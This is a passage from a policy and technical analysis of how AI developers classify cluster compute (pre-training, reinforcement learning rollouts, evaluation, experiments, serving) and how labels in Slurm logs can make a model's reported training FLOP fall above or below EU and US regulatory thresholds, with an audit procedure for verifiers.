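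Some idle time gets a label before finance is involved. A reservation sets machines aside for certain users or accounts. If the machines go unused, the Slurm scheduler books the time in equal shares to everyone who could have used them, according to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*. If a training account and a research account could both use 10,000 reserved chips for a day and neither did, each would show 120,000 chip-hours. The US supercomputing centre NERSC instead charges the project that requested the machines for the whole period, whether or not it uses them, according to NERSC's *Reservations*.

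### From cost centres to a legal total

Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether a job's compute counts towards the regulatory figure depends mainly on where the job's output went. A cost centre shows who pays for the job, so whoever compiles the figure, probably someone in a legal or compliance team, may get it wrong by adding up the cost centres with "training" in their names.

The next table divides the example developer's work on its model among three cost centres. It includes the same 76 million chip-hours of pre-training, learner updates and rollouts as before, plus some work that the guidelines leave out. Some of the rollouts ran on serving chips at night, and the company charges each job according to the machine pool it ran on.

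| Work | Cost centre | Chip-hours | Counts in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 52 million | Yes |
| Learner updates | Post-training | 10 million | Yes |
| Rollouts on the team's own chips | Post-training | 8 million | Yes |
| Training reward models | Post-training | 5 million | No |
| Evaluation | Post-training | 4 million | No |
| Rollouts on serving chips | Serving | 6 million | Yes |

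The pre-training and post-training cost centres add up to 79 million chip-hours, or 1.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The correct total is 76 million chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two FLOP totals are the same when rounded to two significant figures, but only because the 9 million chip-hours wrongly included nearly cancel out the 6 million left out.

This agreement would not hold if the company reorganised its work. If all 14 million chip-hours of rollouts moved to serving chips the following year, the two cost centres would add up to 71 million. If evaluation also moved to a separate team, they would add up to 67 million, or 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York, although the model took as much compute as before and nobody had tried to lower the figure. The split between R&D and other costs in a published income statement would not help, because it follows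 accounting rules with yet another purpose.

### What a written classification policy would have to fix

A company can avoid much of this by giving each job a separate label for regulatory reporting and leaving the budget labels unchanged. Dean and Larsen propose a label of this kind, a field that records whether inference output feeds into training. The company would also need a written policy for how staff fill it in.

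The policy first has to state the deciding test so that an engineer can apply it to a job. For the EU total, engineers could apply the contribution test by answering where the job's output will go. "Not yet known" should be an allowed answer, since people often can't tell when they submit a job. Counting these jobs as training until someone gives a definite answer would remove any advantage in not giving one. The policy also needs a rule for splitting a job with two purposes, such as by the hours spent on each.

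A label that is correct when a job is submitted can become wrong if someone later reuses the job's output for another purpose. A workable policy might be to assign a provisional label at submission and review it at certain events, such as when a dataset enters a training run or the company continues training from an experimental checkpoint. A final review before release would catch jobs whose output someone reused in the meantime.

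The policy must also name who may change a label. In Slurm, users can edit the comment on their own jobs after the jobs finish, and a job's WCKey can be renamed. SchedMD doesn't list the account as editable at that stage, but a coordinator, usually the account's manager, can reassign the accounts of jobs under their control. For the regulatory label, it would be safer to require approval from someone whose budget and quota don't depend on the label chosen. The rule should also cover scripts, because some companies correct labels automatically once the billing data arrives.

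Finally, the company needs a record of every label change, with the old and new labels, the time, the person and the reason. Slurm's own records are probably not enough. Slurm logs who changed accounts and similar settings, what they did and when, but SchedMD's description of that log does not mention edits to individual jobs. SchedMD also warns that correcting the resources recorded for a finished job permanently erases the original value. A company could keep the original values by copying each job record to a separate store where staff can add entries but not overwrite them.

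A written policy gives a verifier a standard to check labels against, though it does not prevent someone from knowingly entering a false one. The change record would show, for instance, if someone moved 1,400 rollout jobs out of the training total in the week before the company filed its report.

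## Model-building work booked as research or evaluation

The research category is large enough to include work that helps build a released model without growing much. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending at three AI companies. If the example developer's 76 million training chip-hours were a similar share, its other R&D would total between 260 and 720 million chip-hours. Moving about 7 million chip-hours from training to research would bring the model below 10²⁶ FLOP and enlarge the research category by only 1 to 3%.

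### How an experiment becomes part of a released model

The table lists the ways in which work filed as research or evaluation can enter a released model.

| What happens to the output | What the job computed | When the team knew the purpose | Record that would show the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later run continues its checkpoint | Weight updates | Usually after seeing the results | The checkpoint path in the later run's settings |
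| Engineers merge its weights into the model | Weight updates on a separate branch | At the start for a planned merge, otherwise after comparing branches | The merge script's list of input checkpoints |
| Its model becomes a teacher in distillation | The teacher's weight updates, then its outputs for the student | Often after the teacher's training | The teacher's name in the student's settings |
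| Its text becomes training data | Generated text | At the start for a planned dataset, later for a trial batch | The dataset's list of source jobs |
| Its scores decide which data to keep | Quality scores for existing text | Usually at the start | The score files stored with the dataset |
| Evaluation answers become training data | Answers and their scores | When someone selects the answers | The dataset's list of source jobs |

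When a company continues training from a research checkpoint, a large share of the model's compute can stay booked as research. Suppose a research team at the example developer tests a new training recipe on a model with 500 billion parameters and stops after 5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The results are good, so the company continues from that checkpoint to 25 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but the first fifth is logged as research. If nobody corrects the label, the model's reported total falls from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

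The European Commission counts the compute behind any weights a model starts from, so the first fifth belongs in the EU total. Its definition of a large pre-training run, quoted in Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), allows for "smaller experimental training runs" beforehand, but the experiment in this example is the start of the large run itself.

A job's final status does not show whether the company discarded the result. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-chip Japanese cluster on which a single project adapted two models of about 70 billion parameters to medical text. Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of the chip time. Users often set a high step limit and stop a run once the model stops improving, so a "cancelled" job may have produced the final weights.

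Erben and colleagues note in their Joint Research Centre study that some developers routinely merge models. They recommend counting a shared base model once, then adding the compute used separately by each merged branch. With a base of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and three branches of 5 × 10²⁴ each, the total is 9 × 10²⁵. If two of the branches were booked as research and left out, the total would fall to 8 × 10²⁵. Averaging several checkpoints from one run adds nothing to the total, because each checkpoint already includes the compute of the earlier ones. Erben and colleagues concede that adding up branches overstates the gain in capability, since merging brings diminishing returns.

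Distillation uses compute to train a teacher model, run it to produce outputs for a student model, and train the student. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models by distilling a larger one, Behemoth, according to Epoch AI. The EU guidelines let a company leave out the teacher's training, so it can use an experimental model of any size as a teacher without counting that model's training compute in the student's total.

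Running the teacher counts toward the student's total unless the outputs are public, and it can take more compute than training the student. A teacher with 2 trillion parameters uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to process 5 trillion tokens, while training a student with 500 billion parameters on the same text uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The accounting is harder in co-distillation, where teacher and student train together. A single calculation can produce both the teacher's update and the student's target, so it belongs in both models' totals.

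*It's All Training* (2026), by the company PleIAs and several universities, gives an unusually complete account of the compute used for a synthetic dataset called SYNTH. It covers every Slurm job connected with the dataset, including development jobs. The jobs took 16,044 GPU-hours, including 10,804 for text generation, 4,936 for training and 71 for evaluation. Producing the final dataset took 6,145 GPU-hours.

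The team trained four models on the dataset. One of them, with 600 million parameters, could have any of three totals:

- 843 GPU-hours for its own pre-training;
- 2,379 GPU-hours with a quarter of the dataset's cost added, which is how the team calculates it;
- about 7,000 GPU-hours with the whole dataset added, which is roughly what the EU guidelines would require if the dataset were private.

PleIAs published SYNTH, so the EU figure would be the lowest of the three. At least 4,600 GPU-hours were spent generating text that did not go into the final dataset. If the dataset were private, whether those hours counted would depend on if the text was rejected candidates or the output of failed experiments.

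A developer can also state which compute it left out of its count. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,200 GPU-hours for the stages that led to the released model. It excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches, ablations (runs that remove one element to see what it contributed) and "translation inference". The EU guidelines would permit most of these omissions. But if the team trained on private translations written by a model, the compute used to produce them would count as synthetic data generation. The listed hours are far too few to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but a verifier can use such a list to decide what to ask about.

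Filtering usually takes much less compute than generation. A filter with 1 billion parameters that reads 50 trillion tokens uses 10²³ FLOP, though one with 100 billion parameters would use 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would count data selection that depends on the model's current performance, because the choices are specific to that model. By the same reasoning, they would probably leave out a general quality filter, whose results any model could use.

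### Measuring a model and selecting its outputs

Evaluation software gives a model a set of prompts, records the answers and scores them. A team can use the scores to measure the model or to pick the best answers to train on. Both uses can involve the same software, model and grader, so the jobs may look identical in the scheduler log.

Evaluation and model-building can both involve having another AI model grade answers. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes evaluation jobs that called OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge a model's conversations. Erben and colleagues explain that the Allen Institute for AI used much the same step to build its model Tülu 405B. Several models answered a set of prompts, a strong model such as GPT-4o graded the answers, and the institute trained Tülu on pairs of better and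 worse ones. The institute used only some of the answers, but under the EU rule on discarded samples, the compute used to generate the rest would also count as training compute if the data were private.

Developers normally keep benchmark questions out of training, because a test is worthless if the model has already seen the answers. An "evaluation" that uses prompts from the training set is therefore worth checking, although teams also use such prompts to measure progress. Generating many answers per prompt is weaker evidence of model-building, since repeated attempts also show how reliably a model succeeds. The best evidence is what happened to the answers afterwards. If a dataset's list of source jobs includes the evaluation, the company used the evaluation to select data, whatever it originally planned.

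Some evaluations steer training without supplying text for it. The Shanghai laboratory tested checkpoints during pre-training so its engineers could adjust the run. When people read the scores and decide what to change, the work fits the EU exclusions for diagnostics and for lessons that humans learn. If a program instead reads the scores and changes the mix of training data, the evaluation works as a data filter. Erben and colleagues would count this, and a company would struggle to call it purely diagnostic under the EU guidelines.

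### Evaluation's share of chip time

The Shanghai study is the best-known public breakdown of a language-model cluster's use by purpose. It covers two clusters, Kalos (2,416 chips) and Seren (2,288 chips), from March to August 2023. In Kalos, evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of chip time, while pre-training made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of chip time. In Seren, which also ran fine-tuning and multimodal work, pre-training made up 0.9% of jobs and used 69.5% of chip time.

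The gap arises because an evaluation typically needed fewer than four chips, while pre-training often needed more than a hundred. The evaluation chips were also often idle. In one test of short programming problems, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time, and checking the finished programs took another 19%.

These shares are historical and depend on how jobs were labeled. The researchers sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as job names, so a misnamed job would have been put in the wrong category. The laboratory served its models from a separate cluster, so every share is larger than it would be in a fleet that also served customers.

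Evaluation also took a small share of compute in newer records of large projects. It took 0.4% of the GPU-hours in the SYNTH accounts. Konishi and colleagues sorted jobs by size instead of purpose, and found that jobs on a single eight-chip machine, which included evaluation and data preparation, were 76.9% of the total but used 1.8% of the chip time. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a study of small language models, final evaluation took about 78 of 577 recorded GPU-hours, or 13%. Small models need little training, so a full set of tests takes a larger share of the compute.

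The most useful comparison for a verifier is between evaluation and pre-training. In Kalos, evaluation used less than one chip-hour for every hundred used for pre-training. At that rate, the example developer would need about 440,000 chip-hours to evaluate a model that took 52 million to pre-train, but it booked 4 million as evaluation. Moving 7 million chip-hours of model-building work into evaluation would raise the total to 11 million, or 21 for every hundred of pre-training. That ratio would look odd for a large model, but a verifier who compared evaluation with the fleet total could easily overlook it, because 11 million is only 1.3% of the whole fleet's time.

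The 4 million chip-hours may be genuine evaluation work, because agentic evaluations have raised the normal level of compute use. In these tests, a model works on a long task by itself, using tools and correcting its mistakes. The next table compares a question-and-answer test with an agentic one for a 500-billion-parameter model, using invented but plausible sizes.

| | Questions and answers | Agentic tasks |
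|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 10 million |
| FLOP per checkpoint | 10²⁰ | 10²³ |
| Chip-hours per checkpoint | 70 | 70,000 |
| Chip-hours for 50 checkpoints | 3,500 | 3.5 million |

Some agentic tests also need chips for the task itself. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents must build other AI systems, through tasks that include pre-training and reinforcement learning. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the pre-training task, it kept all four of its GPUs busy for much of the session. Such a job involves real training but is still an evaluation, as long as the company does not use the resulting weights or data in its own models.

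None of these traces gives a separate share for agentic tests, so no fixed percentage can separate a normal evaluation budget from a suspicious one. A verifier could instead ask which tests the company ran, on how many checkpoints, and with how many attempts and tokens, then calculate the compute from the answers. The company would need to explain a gap of several million chip-hours between that figure and the booked amount. For example, if the company could name only the question-and-answer test in the table, almost all of its 4 million chip-hours would be unexplained.

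### Whether experiments should count

The Frontier Model Forum wants to exclude discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion because they see a company's discarded experiments, like published research, as a contribution to general knowledge. A developer who learns from another laboratory's paper does not add that laboratory's compute to its own total.

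Counting experiments towards a compute threshold could also penalise careful companies. Suppose two companies each train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but one first uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on small trial runs to check whether its recipe is stable and safe. If trials counted, only that company would cross a 10²⁶ threshold, even though its model might be no more capable. Erben and colleagues warn more generally that thresholds may discourage valuable research that needs a lot of compute.

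The weakness in this case is that experiments can greatly improve a model without leaving any weights in it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, but more for development overall, including experiments. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding, so a total without experiments probably fell while capability rose. Adding experiments would not necessarily give a better measure, because their lessons carry over to later models and nobody has a sound way to divide the compute among the models.

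A more practical objection is that companies often decide what an experiment was for after they have seen the result. Suppose a company starts five full-size runs as experiments, each using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and releases the best one. It would report 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and leave out the other 1.2 × 10²⁶ as discarded branches. The European Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed them to find the ones it kept, and the same reasoning could apply to the four discarded runs. The argument for treating the runs differently is that the released weights contain only one run's training, and picking the best of five probably adds much less capability than training one model five times as long.

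The exclusion seems reasonable for experiments that contribute only lessons, but nobody can know when a job starts whether that will be true of it. A company that relies on the exclusion could keep a record of what happened to the weights and outputs of each large experiment. The example developer could fit at most about 1,000 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP or more into its yearly R&D, so the list would be short enough for a verifier to check against the released model's starting checkpoints and datasets.

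## Reinforcement learning rollouts booked as inference

Generating rollouts can now take more chip time than any other stage of building a model. The AI company Reflection pre-trained its open-weight model Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It then used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning. That comes to 3.2 million chip-hours of pre-training and 7.1 million of reinforcement learning. About four fifths of the reinforcement learning chips were generating rollouts. A company that booked rollouts on this scale as inference would leave more than half of the two stages' chip time out of its training total.

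### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe the cycle for a model with 106 billion parameters from the company Prime Intellect:

1. The system draws 256 prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. The current model writes 16 rollouts for each prompt, or 4,096 in total.
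3. A grader scores each rollout, for example by checking the answer or running tests on the code.
4. The learner compares each score with the average for that prompt, and changes the weights to make the better rollouts more likely.
5. The system sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts.

Each cycle took about 25 minutes. *DORA* (2026), a paper on training software, divides the same work into three stages: rollout, preparation (computing scores and reference values) and model training, which is the only stage that changes weights.

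The comparison in step 4 explains why developers throw many rollouts away. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts solve a problem, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the learner gets no signal. Senghaas and colleagues discard these groups. They also discard any rollout that took so long to write that more than eight versions of the model contributed to it. The discarded rollouts used as much computation per token as the ones they kept.

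### Where the rollouts run

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to divide chips between generation and training. The two can take turns on the same chips, run on separate chips but wait for each other at every step, or run continuously on separate chips.

Long rollouts make the continuous method attractive. In Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour. In about a fifth of steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. If generation and training had taken turns, most of the chips would have sat idle until the slowest rollout finished. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that will not start a continuous run unless generation and training have separate chips.

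The chips that generate rollouts usually run the same software that companies use to serve customers. Beam used SGLang, and INTELLECT-3 used vLLM on standard servers that accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's public service. Prime Intellect added commands for loading the latest weights and restoring the original ones. An engineer who labels jobs by the software they run would therefore label these rollouts as inference, which would correctly describe the software.

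The rollouts can also run far from the learner. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a central cluster while volunteers generated the rollouts on their own machines. Sending out the 62-gigabyte weight file took 14 minutes on average, so the volunteers used weights at least two steps old. In an earlier test on a smaller model, weights up to four steps old gave the same results as fresh ones. A company that rented generation capacity elsewhere could therefore record the learner updates in its own scheduler log but have the rollouts only on a supplier's invoice.

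The layout also affects how many labels there are. When generation and training take turns on the same chips, one job normally covers both. Beam's learner and generators had separate chips but belonged to one job, so a single label could have covered them too. If a company submits generation as a separate job, it gets its own label, and the scheduler log may not link it to the learner. *CTRL* (2026) runs generation and training on every chip at the same time, so a label attached to a machine cannot separate them.

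### The arithmetic of generation and updates

Let N be the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active.

A model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, with 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change.

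If the learner keeps one generated token in four, the developer generates four tokens for each one it trains on:

generation = 4 × 2N = 8N

update = 6N

generation's share of FLOP = 8N / 14N ≈ 57%

The example developer's figures follow this pattern. Its 500-billion-parameter model generated 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and trained on 5 trillion of them (1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

The share is different when measured in chip-hours, because generation uses chips less efficiently than training does. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each weight it reads from memory in many calculations. In generation, the model must finish each token before starting the next, so the chip reads the weights again for every token and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Processing many rollouts at once narrows the gap but rarely closes it. Epoch AI assumes utilisation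 of 15 to 35% for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning.

Dividing each amount of work by its utilisation gives the relative chip time. With 10% for generation and 40% for updates:

generation = 8N / 0.10 = 80N

update = 6N / 0.40 = 15N

generation's share of chip-hours = 80N / 95N ≈ 84%

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of filtering.

| Tokens generated per token trained on | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip-hours |
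|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 57% |
| 4 | 57% | 84% |
| 12 | 80% | 94% |

A report for a compute threshold uses FLOP, so 57% is the relevant share for the one-in-four case. Budgets and invoices are based on chip-hours and would show 84%. Converting between the two requires a separate utilisation rate for each stage. The example developer's rollouts take 56 million chip-hours at 10% utilisation. An investigator who applied the learner's 40% to those hours would calculate 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the true figure. If a job runs on more than one chip model, the calculation also needs the peak speed of each. *AReaL-Hex* (2025), for example, spreads one reinforcement learning job over two Nvidia models, the H800 and the H20.

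A company that intends to include its rollouts can also undercount them by counting tokens in the wrong place. The learner's records show only the 5 trillion tokens it trained on. Estimating generation compute from those records would give 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁵. The example model's total would then be 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold of 10²⁶.

The 2N and 6N figures are only a starting point, because they leave out several kinds of work:

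- When a model uses tools, it has to read the results as well as write its own text, at about 2N per token read. New input tokens outnumbered generated ones for much of Beam's run, even though the servers reused stored results for more than 94% of the input.
- The stored results go out of date when the weights change. Beam's servers then recomputed the whole conversation so far at the model's next turn.
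- Jaghouar and colleagues passed the finished rollouts through the model again on the training cluster to obtain token probabilities, which adds about 2N per token.

A verifier would therefore need separate counts of tokens read, tokens generated and tokens trained on.

### Scoring models and tool environments

Checking a maths answer against a known solution takes almost no computation, but scoring a rollout with another AI model can take more than generating it did. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to score a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, scoring takes 14 billion FLOP per token and generation takes 6 billion.

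Wilhelm and Kao tested different splits of a fixed compute budget between rollouts, updates and scoring to find which gave the best result. With rule-based scores, the best runs used about 72% of their FLOP on updates. With the scoring model, they used about 44%, which Wilhelm and Kao attribute to the compute the scorer itself used, not to a smaller need for learning. Rollouts took a small share in these experiments partly because the model wrote only two answers per prompt. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that papers report compute for rollouts, updates and scoring separately, which would also help a verifier who suspects that one of them is missing.

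Large projects often save compute by scoring selectively. Beam's judge model reviewed only the rollouts that had passed an automated check, to catch cheating. INTELLECT-3 used a 7-billion-parameter judge to recheck maths answers that simple rules had marked wrong. Reflection ran its judge as a separate service with weights fixed during training. An engineer could reasonably book such a service as inference, although its compute probably counts under the EU guidelines.

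A teacher model can also replace the grader. To build the final version of Beam, Reflection had a student model generate rollouts. Two specialised versions of Beam acted as teachers, and the only score was the probabilities they supplied for what the student should have given each token. The teachers processed the student's text by running inference on separate servers, and the student could not have learned without this step.

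Models that learn to use tools also need somewhere to run them. Reflection spread its sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can run commands) over more than 20 clusters in four regions. INTELLECT-3 used more than 4,000 sandboxes at once for programming tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model that operates a computer from screenshots, reports up to 2,000 active environments. These environments mostly run ordinary software and add little to a FLOP total, but they lengthen rollouts because the model has to wait for each result. A record of sandbox use does not prove that a job was training, since Reflection also used its sandboxes for evaluations and synthetic data generation.

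### Generation's share in published systems

Jaghouar and colleagues report generation's share of compute most directly. In INTELLECT-2's two main runs, generation took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, or 82% of the total. By the simple arithmetic, that is about 13 generated tokens for every token trained on. They kept sampling until they had a full batch of rollouts useful for training, and they expect generation's share to rise further as models attempt harder tasks and succeed less often.

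Other developers report how many chips they assigned to each task. The last column of the table converts these counts into FLOP, assuming 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for updates, except for INTELLECT-2, where it gives the reported figure.

| System | Set-up | Generation's share of chips | Generation's share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion parameters, volunteers' machines | – | 82% |
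| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | 12 billion active parameters, 480 H200 chips | 73% | 41% |
| Qwen-CUA (2026) | 17 billion active parameters, 512 H200 chips | 50% | 20% |
| Beam (2026) | 23.4 billion active parameters, about 10,500 GB300 chips | 80–84% | 49–57% |

The converted figures are rough because the true utilisation rates probably differ between systems. The share also depends on how efficient the training software is. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) tested every split of eight chips between generation and training. The best split was two for generation and six for training with the older software, but five for generation and three for training with software that trained faster. *AREAL-DTA* used small models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but the same effect should appear in larger systems, since faster training needs more rollouts to keep the training chips busy.

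Because these shares vary so much, a verifier cannot estimate missing rollouts from a standard ratio. A minimum is easier to defend. If the model generated every token and the learner trained on each one once, generation took at least 2N FLOP per token and updates took 6N, so rollouts used at least a third as much compute as updates. A company that declares 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for learner updates should therefore also declare at least 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for rollouts. The minimum would be lower if the learner trained on the same rollouts several times or if much of the text came from tools, and the company could show either from its settings.

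### Reinforcement learning's share of total training compute

A few years ago, the label on rollouts hardly mattered because developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it, Epoch AI estimates. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more compute in the later stages. One estimate that Epoch AI cites is that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months, though Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year. DeepSeek's R1, at about 20%, was an early sign of the change.

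Beam shows how far the shift had gone by late 2026, at least at one company. Reinforcement learning took 69% of the chip-hours spent on pre-training and reinforcement learning combined. Its share of FLOP is smaller and harder to estimate. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For reinforcement learning, the hardware method gives about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using Reflection's peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 5% utilisation, the low end of Epoch AI's range. The low end seems right because even Beam's pre-training averaged only 18%.

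The parameter method gives a second estimate as a check. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts. If each had 100,000 tokens, which is only a guess, generating and training on all of them would take 8N FLOP per token, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Reinforcement learning accounts for roughly 36 to 46% of the combined FLOP under the two estimates.

Reinforcement learning's share of compute may keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model of a given size, the best share for pre-training fell as the budget grew, though more pre-training was sometimes still better when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. Reflection and Prime Intellect report that their models were still improving when reinforcement learning ended, which gives developers a reason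 to run it for longer.

Researchers who compare training methods already have to count the compute used for both generation and training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) includes both in its compute figures for reinforcement learning. If generation were left out, a method that needed very many rollouts could appear to use little compute.

### Customer conversations that also train a model

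Unlike the rollouts discussed so far, a chatbot's answer to a customer can have two uses. It serves the customer, and the company may later train on it, treating the customer's reaction as a score.

Ordinary customer traffic is an imperfect substitute for rollouts, because reinforcement learning works best on text from a recent version of the model. Qwen-CUA's developers allowed a gap of at most four updates, and Beam's tokens were on average five versions old when the learner used them. A chatbot that keeps the same weights for weeks falls much further behind. Its conversations are more useful for fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate selected answers. A company using live traffic as rollouts would have to update the model on its customer-facing servers often, and its deployment records would show those updates.

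Suppose the example developer's chatbot writes 100 trillion tokens for customers in a year, which takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The company screens all of this text and trains its next model on the best 5 trillion tokens. The new model also has 500 billion parameters, and its pre-training and updates take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the new model's total compute under four possible rules for counting the customer traffic.

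| What counts as training | FLOP added | Model total |
|---|---|---|
| All the traffic the company screened | 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| The traffic it trained on | 5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Half of the traffic it trained on | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Only work it would not otherwise have done | 0 | 9 × 10²⁵ |

Counting everything the company screened would extend the European Commission's treatment of discarded samples to customer traffic. But a developer generates synthetic samples to choose among them, whereas the chatbot wrote the other 95 trillion tokens because customers asked for them. Oddly, the rule would also make a company with more customers report a much higher total than one that trained an identical model on identical text.

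Counting only the extra work makes economic sense, since the company would have paid for the answers anyway. But a verifier has to judge what the company would otherwise have done. A company might offer a free chatbot largely to collect conversations, but say that it would have offered the chatbot anyway. Or a chatbot might write four answers to each question and show the customer one. The other three look like rollouts, but the company could say that it generated four to give the customer the best one. An outsider would struggle to disprove either claim, and the rule would reward a company for moving its rollouts into a product.

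An equal split avoids that question, but a company could justify another fraction just as well.

The most workable rule is probably to count as training all the compute used to generate the traffic that the company trained on. A verifier could check the amount by tracing the training dataset back to the conversations. The rule overstates the extra work only slightly. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so the rule adds at most a third of the compute for one round of training on the same text, unless a much larger model wrote the answers. The rule should also cover answers that no customer saw, including discarded ones, and count them like any other rollouts.

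### Synthetic data made on serving machines

Generating synthetic data with a deployed model usually creates no joint cost to split, because only the machines are shared. When a company uses its chatbot's servers at night to write training text, no customer receives the output. If the text stays private, the EU guidelines count all the compute that generated it.

The compute is hard to measure because a server handles many requests at once, and requests for training text can run alongside those from customers. A server with spare capacity can take on more requests without needing much more time, because generation spends so much time waiting for memory. Suppose a server generates 1 million tokens a minute for customers, and the company adds another million tokens a minute of synthetic data. The FLOP double, while the chip-hours and the bill stay almost the same. An accountant could correctly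 report that the synthetic data added almost nothing to the bill, but a compute total based on that added cost would leave the data out. Splitting the server's FLOP in proportion to tokens avoids this error and assigns half to training.

This division requires a record of each request, because a serving job can run for weeks under one label while it answers customers, runs evaluations and writes training data. Reflection, for example, used an earlier version of Beam to write the examples for the first stage of its post-training. If a company's older model is already in service, requests for training data can go through the same servers as other users' requests and appear in the log as coming from one more user. Dean and Larsen's proposed field for output that feeds into training would have to be attached to each request or user account, because a single value for the whole job would be wrong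 for part of its work.

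## Rebuilding a model's training compute from scheduler logs

An auditor who doubts a reported training total can recalculate it without relying on the company's labels. Scheduler logs show which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. Checkpoints, datasets and settings files show which of those jobs led to the released model. The audit has eight steps:

1. Obtain the raw scheduler logs for every cluster the company owned or rented, including those that serve customers.
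2. Check that the logs are complete, using the machine inventory and cloud invoices.
3. Find the job that wrote the released checkpoint.
4. List that job's inputs, such as its starting checkpoint and datasets, and find the jobs that produced them. Repeat this for each job found, until only outside data and randomly initialised weights remain.
5. Apply the reporting rule to each linked job, since some of them may not count.
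6. Convert each job that counts into FLOP by multiplying chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation.
7. Add up the results, counting each job once even if several paths lead to it.
8. Compare the sum with the reported total and explain every difference.

The label matters only in the last step, where it may explain why the company left a job out.

Tracing a job's inputs requires more than the scheduler log, but the submission command and working folder in the log often lead to a settings file that names the starting checkpoint and the data. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that automates this search to predict how long jobs will take. A language model extracts the model, dataset and training settings from a job's command and code, and the software then looks for past jobs with similar details. An auditor could search the same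 way for jobs that resemble a known training run. An identical software image (the packaged programs a job runs in) can also link two jobs.

### Checking the logs for missing jobs

If jobs are missing from the logs, the rebuilt total may be too low. For each machine, the hours spent running jobs, sitting idle and being repaired should add up to the hours the company had it. The example developer's 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and all of them should appear in the logs under one of these three uses.

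A claim that chips were idle needs separate evidence, because an auditor who accepted it as the explanation for any gap could miss an entire model. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) report that two Meta research clusters were in use 83% and 85% of the time on average. At 85% use, the example developer would have about 131 million idle chip-hours, more than the 76 million it needed to build its model.

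At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of the fleet's annual chip-hours, so logs that match the inventory to within 1% could still omit the training run of a model above the EU threshold. Comparing the logs with the inventory machine by machine and hour by hour is safer, and lets the auditor check each gap against repair tickets for that machine and date. This comparison would also catch jobs whose end times Slurm recorded wrongly.

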